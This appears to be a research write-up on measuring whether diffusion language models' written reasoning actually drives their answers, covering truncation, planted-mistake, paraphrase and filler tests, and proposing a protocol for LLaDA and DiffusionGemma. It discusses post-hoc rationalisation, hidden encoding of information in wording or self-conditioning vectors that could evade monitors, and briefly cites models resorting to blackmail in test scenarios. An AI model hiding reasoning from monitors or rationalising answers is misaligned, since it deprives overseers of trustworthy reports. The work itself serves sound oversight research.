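Stopping by step tests which answer the model favours partway through decoding. The experimenter pauses the decoder and reads the model's current prediction at the answer's position. Because this leaves the canvas unedited, the prediction comes from a state the model really passed through. In the example, the prediction is 48 from step 10 onwards. The number of steps doesn't measure how much reasoning the model has done. Ten steps at one token per step yield ten tokens, which could be premises, formatting or the end of the last line. The experimenter also doesn't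 know where the answer will appear until the response is complete, so they must either look up the earlier predictions in the log afterwards or reserve a position for the answer in advance.

The third experiment withholds chosen parts of the reasoning by preventing the sampler from writing to them until the answer has committed. The sampler otherwise runs as usual, with the prompt, canvas length and layout held fixed. This tests whether the model needs those words to reach its answer. The test is informative only for reasoning that would normally commit before the answer. Withholding line 4 in the example could not affect the answer, because a deterministic sampler would still write 48 by step 10. For earlier reasoning, an unchanged answer is still ambiguous, because the model may have used the same value from elsewhere on the canvas ("$18" appears in both line 4 and line 5) or computed it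 without writing it.

All of these experiments need changes to work on DiffusionGemma. The sentences kept after truncation stay in place only if the experimenter pins them. To withhold a position, the experimenter has to put a new random token there at every step and set that position's self-conditioning vector to zero. If a response spans several canvases, the experimenter can truncate the finished ones like autoregressive text, but only at canvas boundaries.

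### How many answers are correct at half the steps

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, stopped LLaDA-8B by step and recorded when its top predictions first matched the reference answer. Their headline figures are that up to 97% of GSM8K items and 99% of MMLU items are correct at half the steps. The GSM8K figure depends heavily on the sampler and the prompt:

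| GSM8K setting, 256 tokens | Correct by 25% of steps | Correct by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident tokens first, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| The same, with the suffix "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random order, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The first and third rows differ in block length as well as in order, so the gap between them isn't due to random order alone. The percentages also count only responses that ended up correct. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, random order scored 63.8% and confidence order 71.3%. The questions answered correctly under random order may therefore be easier, which would make early answers less surprising.

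Leaving out the failures also hides a difference in timing. When LLaDA got a question wrong, its answer usually changed for the last time in the final fifth of decoding, so a sample that included wrong answers would have a smaller share of answers settled by the halfway point. Wrong answers don't always settle late, though. The wrong price for the glasses was in place by step 10, and Kim and Choi found that LaViDa's right and wrong answers settled about equally early.

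A first match also doesn't show that the answer has settled, because the correct number may rank first at one step and not at the next. Li and colleagues found that answer tokens change much less often than reasoning tokens, which makes such a reversal less likely but doesn't establish how often it happens.

They used the finding to speed up decoding. Their method, Prophet, tracks the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates at each answer position. Once the average gap is large enough, it fills every remaining mask in a single step. With Prophet, LLaDA scored 77.9% on GSM8K in about 160 steps, compared with 77.1% in the full 256 steps without it, so the last 96 or so steps added nothing to accuracy. At one token per step, though, the sampler had already written more than half of the canvas by step 160.

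Lowering the total number of steps is a different experiment from truncation, although the numbers are similar. LLaDA scored 76.2% with a budget of 128 steps and 7.7% with 16. With a smaller budget, the model writes more tokens per step and still fills the canvas, so these scores show how much performance drops when it writes faster and are little evidence of whether it needs the reasoning.

### Reasoning as infilling

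Horvitz and colleagues use a technique they call "reasoning-as-infilling". The model starts from a template with a block of masks for the reasoning, then a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", then ten masks for the answer. It predicts every masked position on each pass, so its current answer is always available.

This allows an early exit. At each step, the decoder adds up the entropies of the answer positions:

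$$H_{\mathrm{UB}} = \sum_{j \in \text{answer}} H(a_j \mid r_{\text{written}}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt with the fixed phrase, $r_{\text{written}}$ is the reasoning written so far, and $a_j$ is the token at answer position $j$. The sum is an upper bound on the uncertainty about the whole answer, because dependence between the tokens can only reduce that uncertainty. When the sum falls below a threshold, the decoder skips the rest of the reasoning and decodes the answer. An early exit stops the reasoning by step and then withholds everything still unwritten.

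With a threshold of 0.1, LLaDA ran 1.3 times faster on GSM8K and its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.6%. Dream needed a threshold of 0.7 to run 1.1 times faster, and its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.7%. Dream's result seems to conflict with Yeom and colleagues' finding that it fills a reserved answer slot almost at once, but the tasks and the criteria both differ. A sampler that ranks positions by confidence can write an answer once it is less uncertain than the other positions, whereas an early exit requires the answer to be nearly certain in absolute terms.

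The experimenter can also fill in the template's answer first and have the model write reasoning to go with it. Horvitz and colleagues supplied the correct answers to 1,419 GSM8K training questions that LLaDA had got wrong. Two judge models rated 38% and 43% of the resulting explanations correct. In one case, LLaDA had written that half an hour's walk at 2 mph covers 2 miles, for a total of 4. Given the answer 3, it wrote that the walk covers 1 mile. When the researchers fine-tuned the base model on explanations it had written to fit known answers, its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, compared with 64.6% after fine-tuning on human-written solutions.

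All of this reasoning is post-hoc by construction, so it is a good control for truncation tests. In the walking example, a cut just before the final sum leaves "2 miles" and "1 mile" on the canvas, which almost any reader would add up to 3. Cutting by position could give this explanation a high AOC even though its answer was fixed before the first word. If known post-hoc reasoning scores as high as ordinary reasoning from the same model, the AOC doesn't distinguish between them.

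### Whether the answer slot causes early answers

Reserving a slot for the answer may change when the model settles on it. Li and colleagues' suffix made correct answers appear earlier, in one problem at step 88 instead of step 119. They attribute this to the format of the response, including where the answer will go, which the model spends its early steps working out when there is no suffix.

Yeom and colleagues found a shift in LLaDA-8B similar to the one in Dream. LLaDA-8B committed to its answers 23% of the way through decoding without a slot and 2% of the way through with one. But for both models, the figures with a slot come from multiple-choice arithmetic and those without come from free-form MATH problems, so the slot may account for only part of the difference.

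A slot may reveal an answer that the model already had but had nowhere to put, or it may prompt the model to answer earlier than it otherwise would. Li and colleagues argue that the suffix contains no information about the answer, which is true but consistent with both explanations. The slot clearly does more than expose the model's state, since the template alone raised the GSM8K accuracy of LLaDA's base model from 13.9% to 51.2%.

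An experimenter can prevent the slot from influencing the reasoning by keeping it out of the original run. At chosen steps, the experimenter copies the canvas, adds the answer phrase and a masked slot to the copy, reads the prediction in one pass and discards the copy. Forced answering works the same way with autoregressive models, where the request for an answer never enters the original reasoning. The readings still show what the model answers when asked, which may differ from what it would have favoured unasked. Once the response is complete, the experimenter can compare the readings with the logged predictions at the answer's actual position. The gap between them would show how strongly the request itself brings the answer forward.

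### What the draft has already contributed

Li and colleagues also show a case in which the correct answer came early. A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the question is how many bolts it takes in total. About halfway through decoding, LLaDA had written both premises and the answer, 3, with the words "3 bolts" just before it. Only the step connecting the premises to the answer, "2 / 2 = 1", was still masked. The model evidently did not need to write that step down before answering, but it may have used the rest of the draft.

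A simple check for LLaDA is to compare the answer at half the steps with the answer at step 0, read through the same kind of slot, because only the canvas passes from one step to the next. If the two differ, the draft changed the answer. In Li and colleagues' runs with the suffix, about 16% of the eventually correct answers first appeared between a quarter and half of the way through, when the sampler had already written at least a quarter of the canvas. If the two answers are the same, the model could have answered without the draft, although the draft may still have kept a less stable answer from changing.

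Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, found early answers and strong dependence on the reasoning in the same model. LLaDA-8B judged whether evidence supported or refuted 500 real-world claims, and wrote a short justification for each verdict. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then withheld the verdict until most of the justification was on the canvas:

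| Share of justification written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter was mostly formatting, which may explain why it did no harm. After that, errors in the justification overturned verdicts that had been correct. By contrast, Yeom and colleagues' answer delay raised accuracy on arithmetic. In both experiments the written text changed the answer, and it presumably helped when it was more reliable than the model's initial answer.

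Devasier also had the model fill in only the verdict beside a finished justification. Accuracy was 97.1% with the dataset's human-written justifications and 57.3% with faulty ones that LLaDA had written to support wrong verdicts. So the verdict depends heavily on the justification when the justification is written first. In an ordinary run, the justification is mostly unwritten when LLaDA commits the verdict, and text written afterwards can't affect the verdict. Early-answer figures are most misleading for the period between the model first predicting a verdict and committing it. A prediction that is correct at step 5 may not be written until step 60, and the 55 tokens written in between could have strengthened it, weakened it or had no effect.

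### A protocol

These steps apply to any diffusion model whose answers are short enough to locate:

1. Decode each question normally, without a reserved slot, and save the canvas and top predictions at every step. For DiffusionGemma, save the self-conditioning vectors too. Keep responses with wrong answers in the sample.
2. Cut the finished reasoning after each sentence, delete what follows, pin the rest, and regenerate the answer. Allow only enough tokens for the answer, so that the model can't resume its reasoning there.
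3. Copy the canvas at regular intervals from step 0 onwards, and read the answer from each copy through a temporary slot.
4. Withhold growing shares of the reasoning that committed before the answer. As a control, withhold equally many formatting tokens that committed just as early.
5. Repeat step 2 on reasoning that the model wrote for an answer fixed in advance.
6. Repeat step 2 on the matched baseline, and give the truncated texts from both models to the same outside reader, along with the questions alone.

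Three curves should come out of this, with the canvas length, block length, number of steps and order of writing stated beside them:

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| By position | Share of reasoning sentences kept | Agreement with the full-reasoning answer, with accuracy plotted separately |
| By step | Share of steps completed, and share of reasoning tokens written | Share of answers that match the final one, and share that match it from then on |
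| By withheld text | Share of pre-answer reasoning withheld | Agreement with the original answer, for reasoning and for formatting tokens |

The first two curves measure nearly the same thing in an autoregressive model, but the gap between them is informative in a diffusion model. If agreement rises late by position but early by step, as it would for the price of the glasses, the text supports the answer but the model settled on the answer first. If both rise late, the model probably developed the reasoning before settling on an answer, and the third curve can show whether the answer depended on those words. AOC should be computed only from the position curve, since the area over a step curve would change with the sampler's schedule.

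An autoregressive baseline may appear to depend more on its reasoning than a diffusion model does simply because it handles truncated solutions less well. Horvitz and colleagues measured the probability that models gave the correct answer partway through a solution. Early in the solution, this probability was a much poorer predictor of whether the solution would end up correct for two autoregressive models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, than for LLaDA. LLaDA was trained on text with random gaps, so a half-finished solution resembles its training data.

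## Perturbation tests

A perturbation test replaces part of the model's reasoning with something false, whereas a truncation test only removes reasoning. If the model relies on the altered part, its answer should change. In arithmetic, the experimenter can calculate the expected new answer in advance.

### Adding mistakes

Lanham and colleagues ran the original version with the same assistant model and eight benchmarks they used for early answering. Another model rewrote one sentence of a finished chain of thought to introduce a mistake. The researchers deleted everything after that sentence, let the assistant finish the reasoning, and asked for its answer. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, the assistant calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose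 4.67%.

The score is again the area over the curve, with the position of the mistake on the horizontal axis. It was 0.52 on AQuA and 0.07 on ARC Easy. All eight benchmarks scored higher than under early answering, perhaps because a mistake pushes the model towards a different answer, while cutting the reasoning short only removes support for the original one. Chance may also have contributed, since the model sampled a new continuation each time and could have changed its answer even without the mistake.

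The television problem also shows how the scoring can go wrong. Lanham and colleagues describe 4.67% as the option closest to 6%, but 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have recorded its answer as unchanged even though it had followed the mistake exactly.

### Effects of single steps

Newer tests estimate how much each step contributes. Suppose a model has to count the pens in 6 boxes of 4, plus 5 loose ones, and writes:

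1. 6 × 4 = 24
2. 24 + 5 = 29
3. Answer: 29

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, add small random offsets to the numbers in a step $s$ to produce an altered step $s'$. They then ask for the answer immediately and record the probability of the model's original answer, $y^*$. The difference the step makes is its average treatment effect:

$$\mathrm{ATE}(c) = P(y^* \mid c, s) - P(y^* \mid c, s')$$

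They measure this once with the earlier steps $c$ intact, which tests whether the step is necessary, and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, which tests whether the step is sufficient by itself. The "True-Thinking Score" is the mean of the two absolute values. For line 2 of the sum, invented probabilities of answering 29 might be:

| | Line 2 intact | Line 2 altered |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1 intact | 0.98 | 0.90 |
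| Line 1 altered | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The effects are 0.08 and 0.54, so the score is 0.31. The model barely needs line 2 when line 1 is correct, because it can add 5 to 24 itself. A test of necessity alone would have missed that line 2 can still lead to the correct answer when line 1 is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's met that definition. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which suggests that the score identifies text the model doesn't need.

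The absolute values don't show whether a step helped or hurt. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that corrupting Gemma's reasoning on PrOntoQA, where it scored 99%, made the correct answer more probable. The paper concludes that Gemma bypassed its reasoning, but a model that ignored the text completely would not have responded to the corruption. Both the sign and the size of an effect therefore need reporting.

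Asking for the answer straight after a step also misses any influence the step has through what the model writes next, so in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) let the model finish its reasoning. For each sentence in 20 long maths traces, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so the model could write a different sentence. They compared the two distributions of final answers, leaving out replacements that meant much the same as the original. Without that filter, "6 × 4 = 24" would look unimportant because the model writes it again nearly every time.

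The two methods rank sentences differently. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, whereas planning and backtracking sentences had the largest effect under resampling. Bogdan and colleagues suggest this is because a plan may already determine the calculations that follow it.

### Models that correct the mistake

Reasoning models often recover from planted errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models on maths, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They altered each model's own reasoning at five points with seven kinds of change, including a wrong step, an invented fact and the opening of an unrelated argument. For each change they sampled eight continuations and counted the model as robust if at least five reached the correct answer. Most models were almost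 always robust, although the smallest did worse and early changes caused more harm. Two of the strongest stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps separated by further reasoning.

The models often responded to a change by expressing doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". In unaltered reasoning, a classifier found doubt in 15.3% of sentences. The share rose sharply right after most kinds of change and returned to normal within about five sentences. Adding "Wait" by hand helped most when a model might otherwise have followed the wrong topic. On logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 percentage points after an unrelated opening inserted a tenth of the way through the reasoning, but by only 0.9 points after a wrong step at the same place.

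An unchanged answer is weak evidence that a model ignored an inserted mistake, since the model may have read the mistake and corrected it. In an autoregressive model, the correction remains in the text and usually makes it longer. For example, QwQ-32B's reasoning grew by 16% after a wrong step. A diffusion model can instead overwrite the mistake, leaving no sign of the mistake or the correction in the finished text.

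### What fails on a canvas

Suppose a diffusion model generated the pens sum, and an experimenter changes the result in line 1 from 24 to 26. A model that uses the altered result should answer 31. If the experimenter leaves the rest of the canvas in place and restarts the decoder, the test can fail in several ways.

The most direct is repair, where the model corrects the wrong token. In DiffusionGemma, an unpinned 26 stays on the canvas only if the model predicts 26 there again at the next step, which is unlikely while line 2 still contains "24 + 5". The 26 would stay in LLaDA and Dream, but some masked models can replace such tokens. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes one that learns from its own errors to correct tokens it has already decoded.

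The model can also change the text before the edit. If the experimenter pins only the 26, the model could replace the equals sign with "<", which would remove the mistake because "6 × 4 < 26" is true.

If the old answer, "Answer: 29", is still on the canvas when the model refills line 2, it can also push the model to end that line in 29. *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) demonstrates the general effect in LLaDA2.1-mini, where a visible token sharply changed the prediction at another masked position and masking that token removed its influence. The experimenter should therefore clear the answer and any line that repeats the original value.

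Even then, the model may fail to switch to an answer of a different length. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma often kept a wrong answer when correcting it would have shifted all the later tokens. A planted error that leads to 31 rather than 29 avoids this problem because both numbers take up the same space, but one that leads to 129 does not.

### Four designs for one sum

Each design below answers a different question, and the same unchanged answer means something different in each.

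| Design | What the experimenter does | What an answer of 29 means |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned edit | Pins line 1 with the 26 in it, clears the rest and regenerates it | The model corrected the mistake in line 2, or its answer did not depend on line 1 |
| Released edit | Writes 26 on the canvas and lets the decoder change anything | The model probably overwrote the 26; if it is still there, the answer did not follow it |
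| Pinned reasoning | Pins all the reasoning with the mistake in it, and regenerates only the answer | The answer came from the question, from an unaltered part of the reasoning, or from a correction the model did not write down |
| Timed edit | Runs the decoder normally to a chosen step, then changes 24 to 26, pins it and continues | The model did not need the original value after that step, or it had already committed to 29 |

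The pinned edit is closest to Lanham and colleagues' test. The model writes line 2 afresh, so that line can help explain why the answer did not change. "24 + 5 = 29" means that the model corrected the error. "26 + 5 = 31" followed by an answer of 29 means that the model carried the error into its reasoning but not into its answer. "26 + 5 = 29" suggests that the total came from somewhere other than the addition, possibly from an answer the model had already filled in below. The decoding log can confirm whether the answer was filled in first. In LLaDA the pinned 26 is visible from the first step, so it can influence even an answer that is committed early.

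A released edit mainly measures how often the model repairs mistakes. In LLaDA and Dream, it is the same as a pinned edit if the experimenter clears the same text. In DiffusionGemma, a mistake can affect the result and then disappear. Engels and colleagues had the model continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In a successful run, the model wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and then replaced it. Similarly, a 26 that lasted one step could change line 2 before the sampler restored the 24. So we can't conclude from the finished text alone that a repaired mistake had no effect.

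With pinned reasoning, the wording of the mistake matters most. If the experimenter alters only line 1, the model can still copy 29 from line 2. Carrying the mistake through changes line 2 to 31, which the model can also copy without following the argument. A better version stops before the total, with "6 × 4 = 26. Then add the 5 loose pens." The model then has to use the wrong value to answer 31.

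*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tried to rule out copying in a navigation model by giving it plausible but wrong reasoning. The model's decisions collapsed about as badly as they had with a simpler injected trace, and the paper concludes that the model follows the argument. But nearly all the reasoning in that task includes a direction in its conclusion. If the wrong versions did too, the model could still have copied the direction word.

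Pinning all the reasoning prevents any visible repair, so this is the cleanest of the designs for LLaDA. Devasier's experiment with faulty justifications used this design, and the verdicts often followed the faulty justifications. In DiffusionGemma, the self-conditioning vector at the pinned position can still carry information favoring 24 from step to step, so the experimenter has to control that vector as well.

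The timed edit preserves the order in which the model built the response. Repeating it at successive steps shows how often the answer changes at each one, and this rate should fall as the answer comes to depend less on line 1. For LLaDA, it must reach zero once the answer is committed. Testing only one step could mislead, judging by a related experiment on two kinds of model that reason in hidden vectors instead of text. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six reasoning vectors to zero at a time and counted changed answers. The share of answers that changed varied considerably between steps and in several cases peaked in the middle. It reached 10 to 20% or more for some models on GSM8K but mostly stayed below 10% on commonsense questions.

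### Resampling from a denoising step

Engels and colleagues propose, as an open problem, adapting Bogdan and colleagues' method to diffusion by resampling from intermediate denoising steps. The simplest version saves the state of a run at some step and finishes the run from there many times with different random seeds. For DiffusionGemma, the saved state has to include the canvas, the self-conditioning vectors and the step number, which sets the temperature. If 60 of 100 continuations from step 3 give the answer 29, and 99 of 100 from step 6 do, the answer probably became fixed between those steps.

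This shows when the decision was made, but not which sentence led to it. To test line 1, the experimenter would clear it, let the model write a replacement, and compare runs where the replacement means something different with runs where the original stays pinned. In autoregressive text, the experimenter also discards everything after the sentence, because all of it was written later. On a diffusion model's canvas, some of the text below line 1 may have been written first. Leaving that text in place makes the model likely to write the same line again, while clearing it removes words that line 1 may have been written to fit. Running both versions would at least show how much this choice changes the result.

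Resampling also needs randomness. LLaDA's most common settings always pick the most likely token, so 100 continuations would be identical. Raising the temperature makes them vary, but the experiment then tests a different decoding method from the one ordinarily used.

### Random tokens in DiffusionGemma

An informal follow-up to Engels and colleagues' paper used a variant of the pinned-reasoning design to test whether DiffusionGemma's answers depend on its reasoning. The experimenters replaced a fraction of the reasoning positions with random tokens, pinned them at every denoising step, and measured how often the answer changed, averaged over several fractions. The baseline was a run with the model's own reasoning pinned unaltered. This baseline matters because pinning finished reasoning itself departs from normal decoding, in which the reasoning and the answer develop together.

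The problems came from four families:

- trick questions with an intuitive but wrong answer
- counting and listing
- hard arithmetic
- chains of steps that compute a value and then transform it

Three language models rated each problem's difficulty after seeing only the problem and its correct answer. The experimenters took the median of the answer's commitment time over five seeds.

The three measures were correlated. On harder problems, the model tended to commit to its answer later, and the answer changed more often when random tokens replaced the reasoning. In ordinary runs, the answer's entropy fell before that of the reasoning when the answer had proved insensitive to the reasoning, but stayed high until the reasoning had settled when the answer had proved sensitive. This is the most direct evidence so far that late answers in DiffusionGemma depend more on their reasoning than early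 ones do, and it supports using commitment order as a first screen for post-hoc reasoning.

The study is small, though, and it tested only one model and compared entropies using a single run per problem. Problem difficulty could also explain part of the correlation. Models are usually less confident in their answers to hard problems, so almost any disturbance might change those answers, even one unrelated to the reasoning. Randomising the same number of tokens outside the reasoning would test this.

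Random tokens also differ from ordinary mistakes because no model would write them as reasoning and they don't point to any particular wrong answer. They resemble the noise in positions that DiffusionGemma has not filled in yet, except that ordinary noise changes from step to step and these tokens stay fixed. The experiment is therefore more like withholding reasoning than adding a mistake. A changed answer means that the model needed something at those positions, but it does not show that the model would have followed a false statement there, as it would have to in the pens sum to reach 31.

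### Controls

A fluent mistake is closer to what the test is meant to measure, but the model may still ignore it. *Thought Branches* (2025) edited the reasoning of autoregressive models in scenarios where they might resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model or context had little effect, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. Alternatives that the same model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. A model might likewise ignore a planted "26", even if it relies heavily on its own calculations. The experimenter can instead clear line 1 and everything that depends on it, then resample until the model makes its own mistake. Random tokens are still useful as a comparison, because they show how much of the effect comes from losing the original text.

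A placebo edit of the same size to irrelevant text shows how much any disturbance changes the answer. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces a model's internal activations at the reasoning tokens. As a placebo, it makes the same replacement at an equal number of random positions elsewhere and averages over several draws. On a diffusion model's canvas, the placebo tokens should also commit at about the same time as the edited reasoning tokens, since tokens that commit early have more opportunity to influence the rest.

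Random decoding requires several seeds. If the answer changes in 8% of reruns without an edit and 30% with an edit, the edit accounts for about 22 percentage points. The no-edit runs need the same pinning and clearing as the edited runs, but with the original 24 instead of the 26.

It is hardest to tell whether the model repaired the edit or disregarded it. One check is to see what the model would predict at the edited position. For LLaDA, the experimenter can do this by masking the 26 in a copy of the canvas. The probability the model gives the 26 while it is visible is less reliable, because standard training for masked models ignores predictions at visible positions, as *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) explains. Those predictions may still carry some information. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) found that, across 2,000 samples,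 the model gave deliberately corrupted image tokens lower probability on average than the correct ones. This may not hold for a wrong number in a sentence.

If the model would keep the 26 and still answers 29, its answer probably didn't depend on line 1. If it would restore the 24, it has the information to repair the mistake, but it may have reached 29 without using line 1. Testers should therefore count four outcomes separately for the pens sum: answers that follow the mistake, answers of 29 with a visible repair, answers of 29 with the mistake left standing, and other answers.

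## Paraphrase and filler tests

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning in ways that readers would miss. The model might encode extra information in its choice of words, which paraphrase tests check for. Or the content might be irrelevant, and the model might benefit only from the extra computation that comes with processing more tokens. Filler tests check whether this computation alone explains the gain from reasoning.

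### The original tests

For the paraphrase test, Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of each chain of thought, then the first two, and so on. The assistant model continued the reasoning from the reworded text and answered. The paraphraser did not receive the question, so it had no incentive to write text that leads to the right answer. The researchers did not reword entire chains because the last few sentences almost always state the answer, which the assistant could have repeated. Accuracy was about the same with the original and reworded text on almost every benchmark, so the gain from reasoning probably did not come from the phrasing.

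That conclusion holds only if the paraphrase would have destroyed a hidden code. A code based on the order of the points, for example, would survive a paraphrase that keeps them in order. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) raises the same objection to a related check from the evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6, noting that if paraphrasing makes no difference, either the model encoded nothing or the paraphrase failed to remove the code.

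For the filler test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with repeated ellipses, up to the length of the longest of the model's 100 chains for that question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some benchmarks it fell slightly. The model was evidently not using the extra tokens for helpful unstated reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but leaves open whether larger models would benefit.

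### Newer models gain from filler

Some models answer more accurately when given filler tokens. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. Kimi K2's accuracy on the equations rose from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question did not help.

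Brauer and colleagues could also decode intermediate values, such as Mozart's age, from the model's internal activity at the filler positions. When they copied that activity from one question to another, the model became much more likely to answer the second question with the first question's answer. The model had therefore computed something specific to the question at the filler positions, even though the filler tokens had no meaning.

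Not all gains from filler come from extra computation on the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models, and many improved with filler, by up to 13 percentage points. The size of the gain depended on the filler, the task and the model. For Qwen3-235B, all 17 kinds of filler helped with counting variables in code, but none helped with multi-step arithmetic. On one multiplication task, the gain remained even when the filler positions could not attend to the question, so the model can't have been working on the problem there. Filler also changes token positions and attention patterns, so the paper does not attribute the gains to extra computation alone.

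Model size does not predict the effect well either. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions, mostly in smaller open models. *Think Fast* (2026) found almost no effect across its benchmarks overall, although repeating the question moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Opus models. The largest gains come from short synthetic problems with a few clear intermediate values and may not carry over to longer tasks.

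Evaluators also have to compare the gain from filler with the gain from written reasoning. Suppose a model scores 50% when it answers immediately, 56% with filler and 90% with written reasoning. Filler reproduces only 6 points of the 40-point gain, so the other 34 most likely come from the content of the reasoning.

### Rewording reasoning on a canvas

Engels and colleagues treat DiffusionGemma's finished text as readable because it resembles the text of autoregressive models and is unlikely to hide anything. A paraphrase test would check that assumption. Suppose the reasoning in the earlier pens sum reads "6 × 4 = 24. Then add the 5 loose pens." and the answer is 29. The test has four steps:

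1. Have a model that has not seen the question reword the reasoning, for instance as "Six fours make 24, and there are 5 pens besides."
2. Pin the reworded text, and clear the old answer and everything after it.
3. For DiffusionGemma, set all the self-conditioning vectors to zero, and keep those at the pinned positions at zero throughout.
4. Regenerate the answer, then repeat steps 2 to 4 with the original wording.

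The vectors need clearing because, even at a pinned position, they can carry the model's preferred phrase from step to step. However, DiffusionGemma normally receives zero vectors only at the start of a canvas, so keeping them at zero next to finished text may itself affect the answer. The run with the original wording controls for this. An alternative is to set each pinned position's vector to the embedding of its pinned token, which is the value it would have if the model were certain of that token.

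The paraphrase must also leave out the answer, which in a diffusion response could appear in any sentence, even the first.

### When the new wording is longer

A paraphrase rarely has the same number of tokens as the original. Suppose the reasoning fills the first 180 positions of a 256-position canvas and the answer begins at position 181. A 200-token paraphrase would extend into the answer's positions. The experimenter therefore has to rebuild the canvas, placing the answer phrase directly after the paraphrase and filling all the remaining positions with noise. Shifting the old answer to later positions would preserve a choice the model made in response to the original wording.

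The new layout leaves 56 positions after the reasoning, compared with 76 before, and the number of blank positions can affect a diffusion model's predictions. The cleanest solution is to generate many paraphrases and keep those with the same number of tokens as the original. If too few match, the experimenter can use both longer and shorter ones and check whether the answer changes more often as the difference in length grows. With LLaDA, the experimenter can also change the length of the canvas to keep the number of blank positions the same. Padding a short paraphrase with dots or spaces would add filler, so it would not solve the problem.

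If the paraphrase is too long for the canvas, the answer moves to the next one. That makes it a different test.

### Why the canvas boundary matters

If the reasoning fills three canvases and the answer is on the fourth, the experimenter can reword the three finished canvases, discard the stored results of reading them, and have the model read the new text before generating the fourth. This version matches the original test because rewording the text changes everything the answer could have received from the reasoning, as it does in an autoregressive model.

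If the reasoning and the answer share a canvas, the finished wording is only part of what could have influenced the answer. The model may have settled on 29 at step 5, using half-written sentences, candidates it never wrote, or tokens it later replaced. Rewording the finished text cannot remove these influences from the original run.

If the answer is still 29 after rewording, the finished reasoning supports 29 in other words too, but the model may have first reached it some other way. If the answer changes, the model is now sensitive to the wording, but it may not have used that wording the first time. For LLaDA, a decoding log can show which sentences the model committed before the answer, and those are the ones worth rewording.

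### The vectors as a second channel

Even a perfect paraphrase of the canvas changes only the tokens, not DiffusionGemma's self-conditioning vectors. Engels and colleagues define the vector for position $i$ at step $t$ as a "soft embedding":

$$s_i^t = \sum_{v} p_i^t(v)\, e_v, \qquad p_i^t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\ell_i^t / \tau_t\right)$$

Here $\ell_i^t$ holds the model's raw scores for every token in the vocabulary, $\tau_t$ is the temperature, $p_i^t(v)$ is the resulting probability of token $v$, and $e_v$ is that token's embedding. Suppose the probabilities at one position are 0.90 for "24", 0.06 for "26" and 0.04 for all other tokens together. A reader sees "24", but the vector includes a small contribution from "26" and even smaller ones from thousands of other tokens. In principle, a model could carry information in those small weights.

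To test whether DiffusionGemma needs them, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors at every position and step, keeping either the $k$ most probable tokens or all tokens with a probability of at least $p$. They left the probabilities of the kept tokens unchanged and divided the rest evenly among all the other tokens, which erased any differences between those tokens. With $p = 0.03$, the example above would keep "24" at 0.90 and "26" at 0.06, and divide the remaining 0.04 evenly.

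On coding, competition maths and graduate-level science questions, keeping only the top 8 tokens or only those above 0.03 matched the unmodified model's scores. Stricter limits tended to lower them. The lower estimate of DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth depends on this result and on people being able to read the remaining tokens.

### Whether the remaining tokens are readable

Engels and colleagues generated responses to 800 user prompts and compared the tokens kept at each step with the finished text. They counted a token as a recognisable guess if it matched a final token within ten positions of its own, or if its embedding was among the 50 closest to one of those final tokens. Of the tokens above 0.03, more than 85% met this definition even at the first steps.

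This criterion is generous because it covers up to 21 positions, each with one exact match and 50 similar tokens, so as many as 1,071 different tokens could count. Commas and common words would often qualify by chance. Comparing the same tokens with an unrelated response would show how many chance matches to expect. A matching token can also be informative. If the model predicts "9" at an intermediate step and "8" in the final text, the "9" probably counts as similar to the final token, but it shows a change of answer that the final text leaves out.

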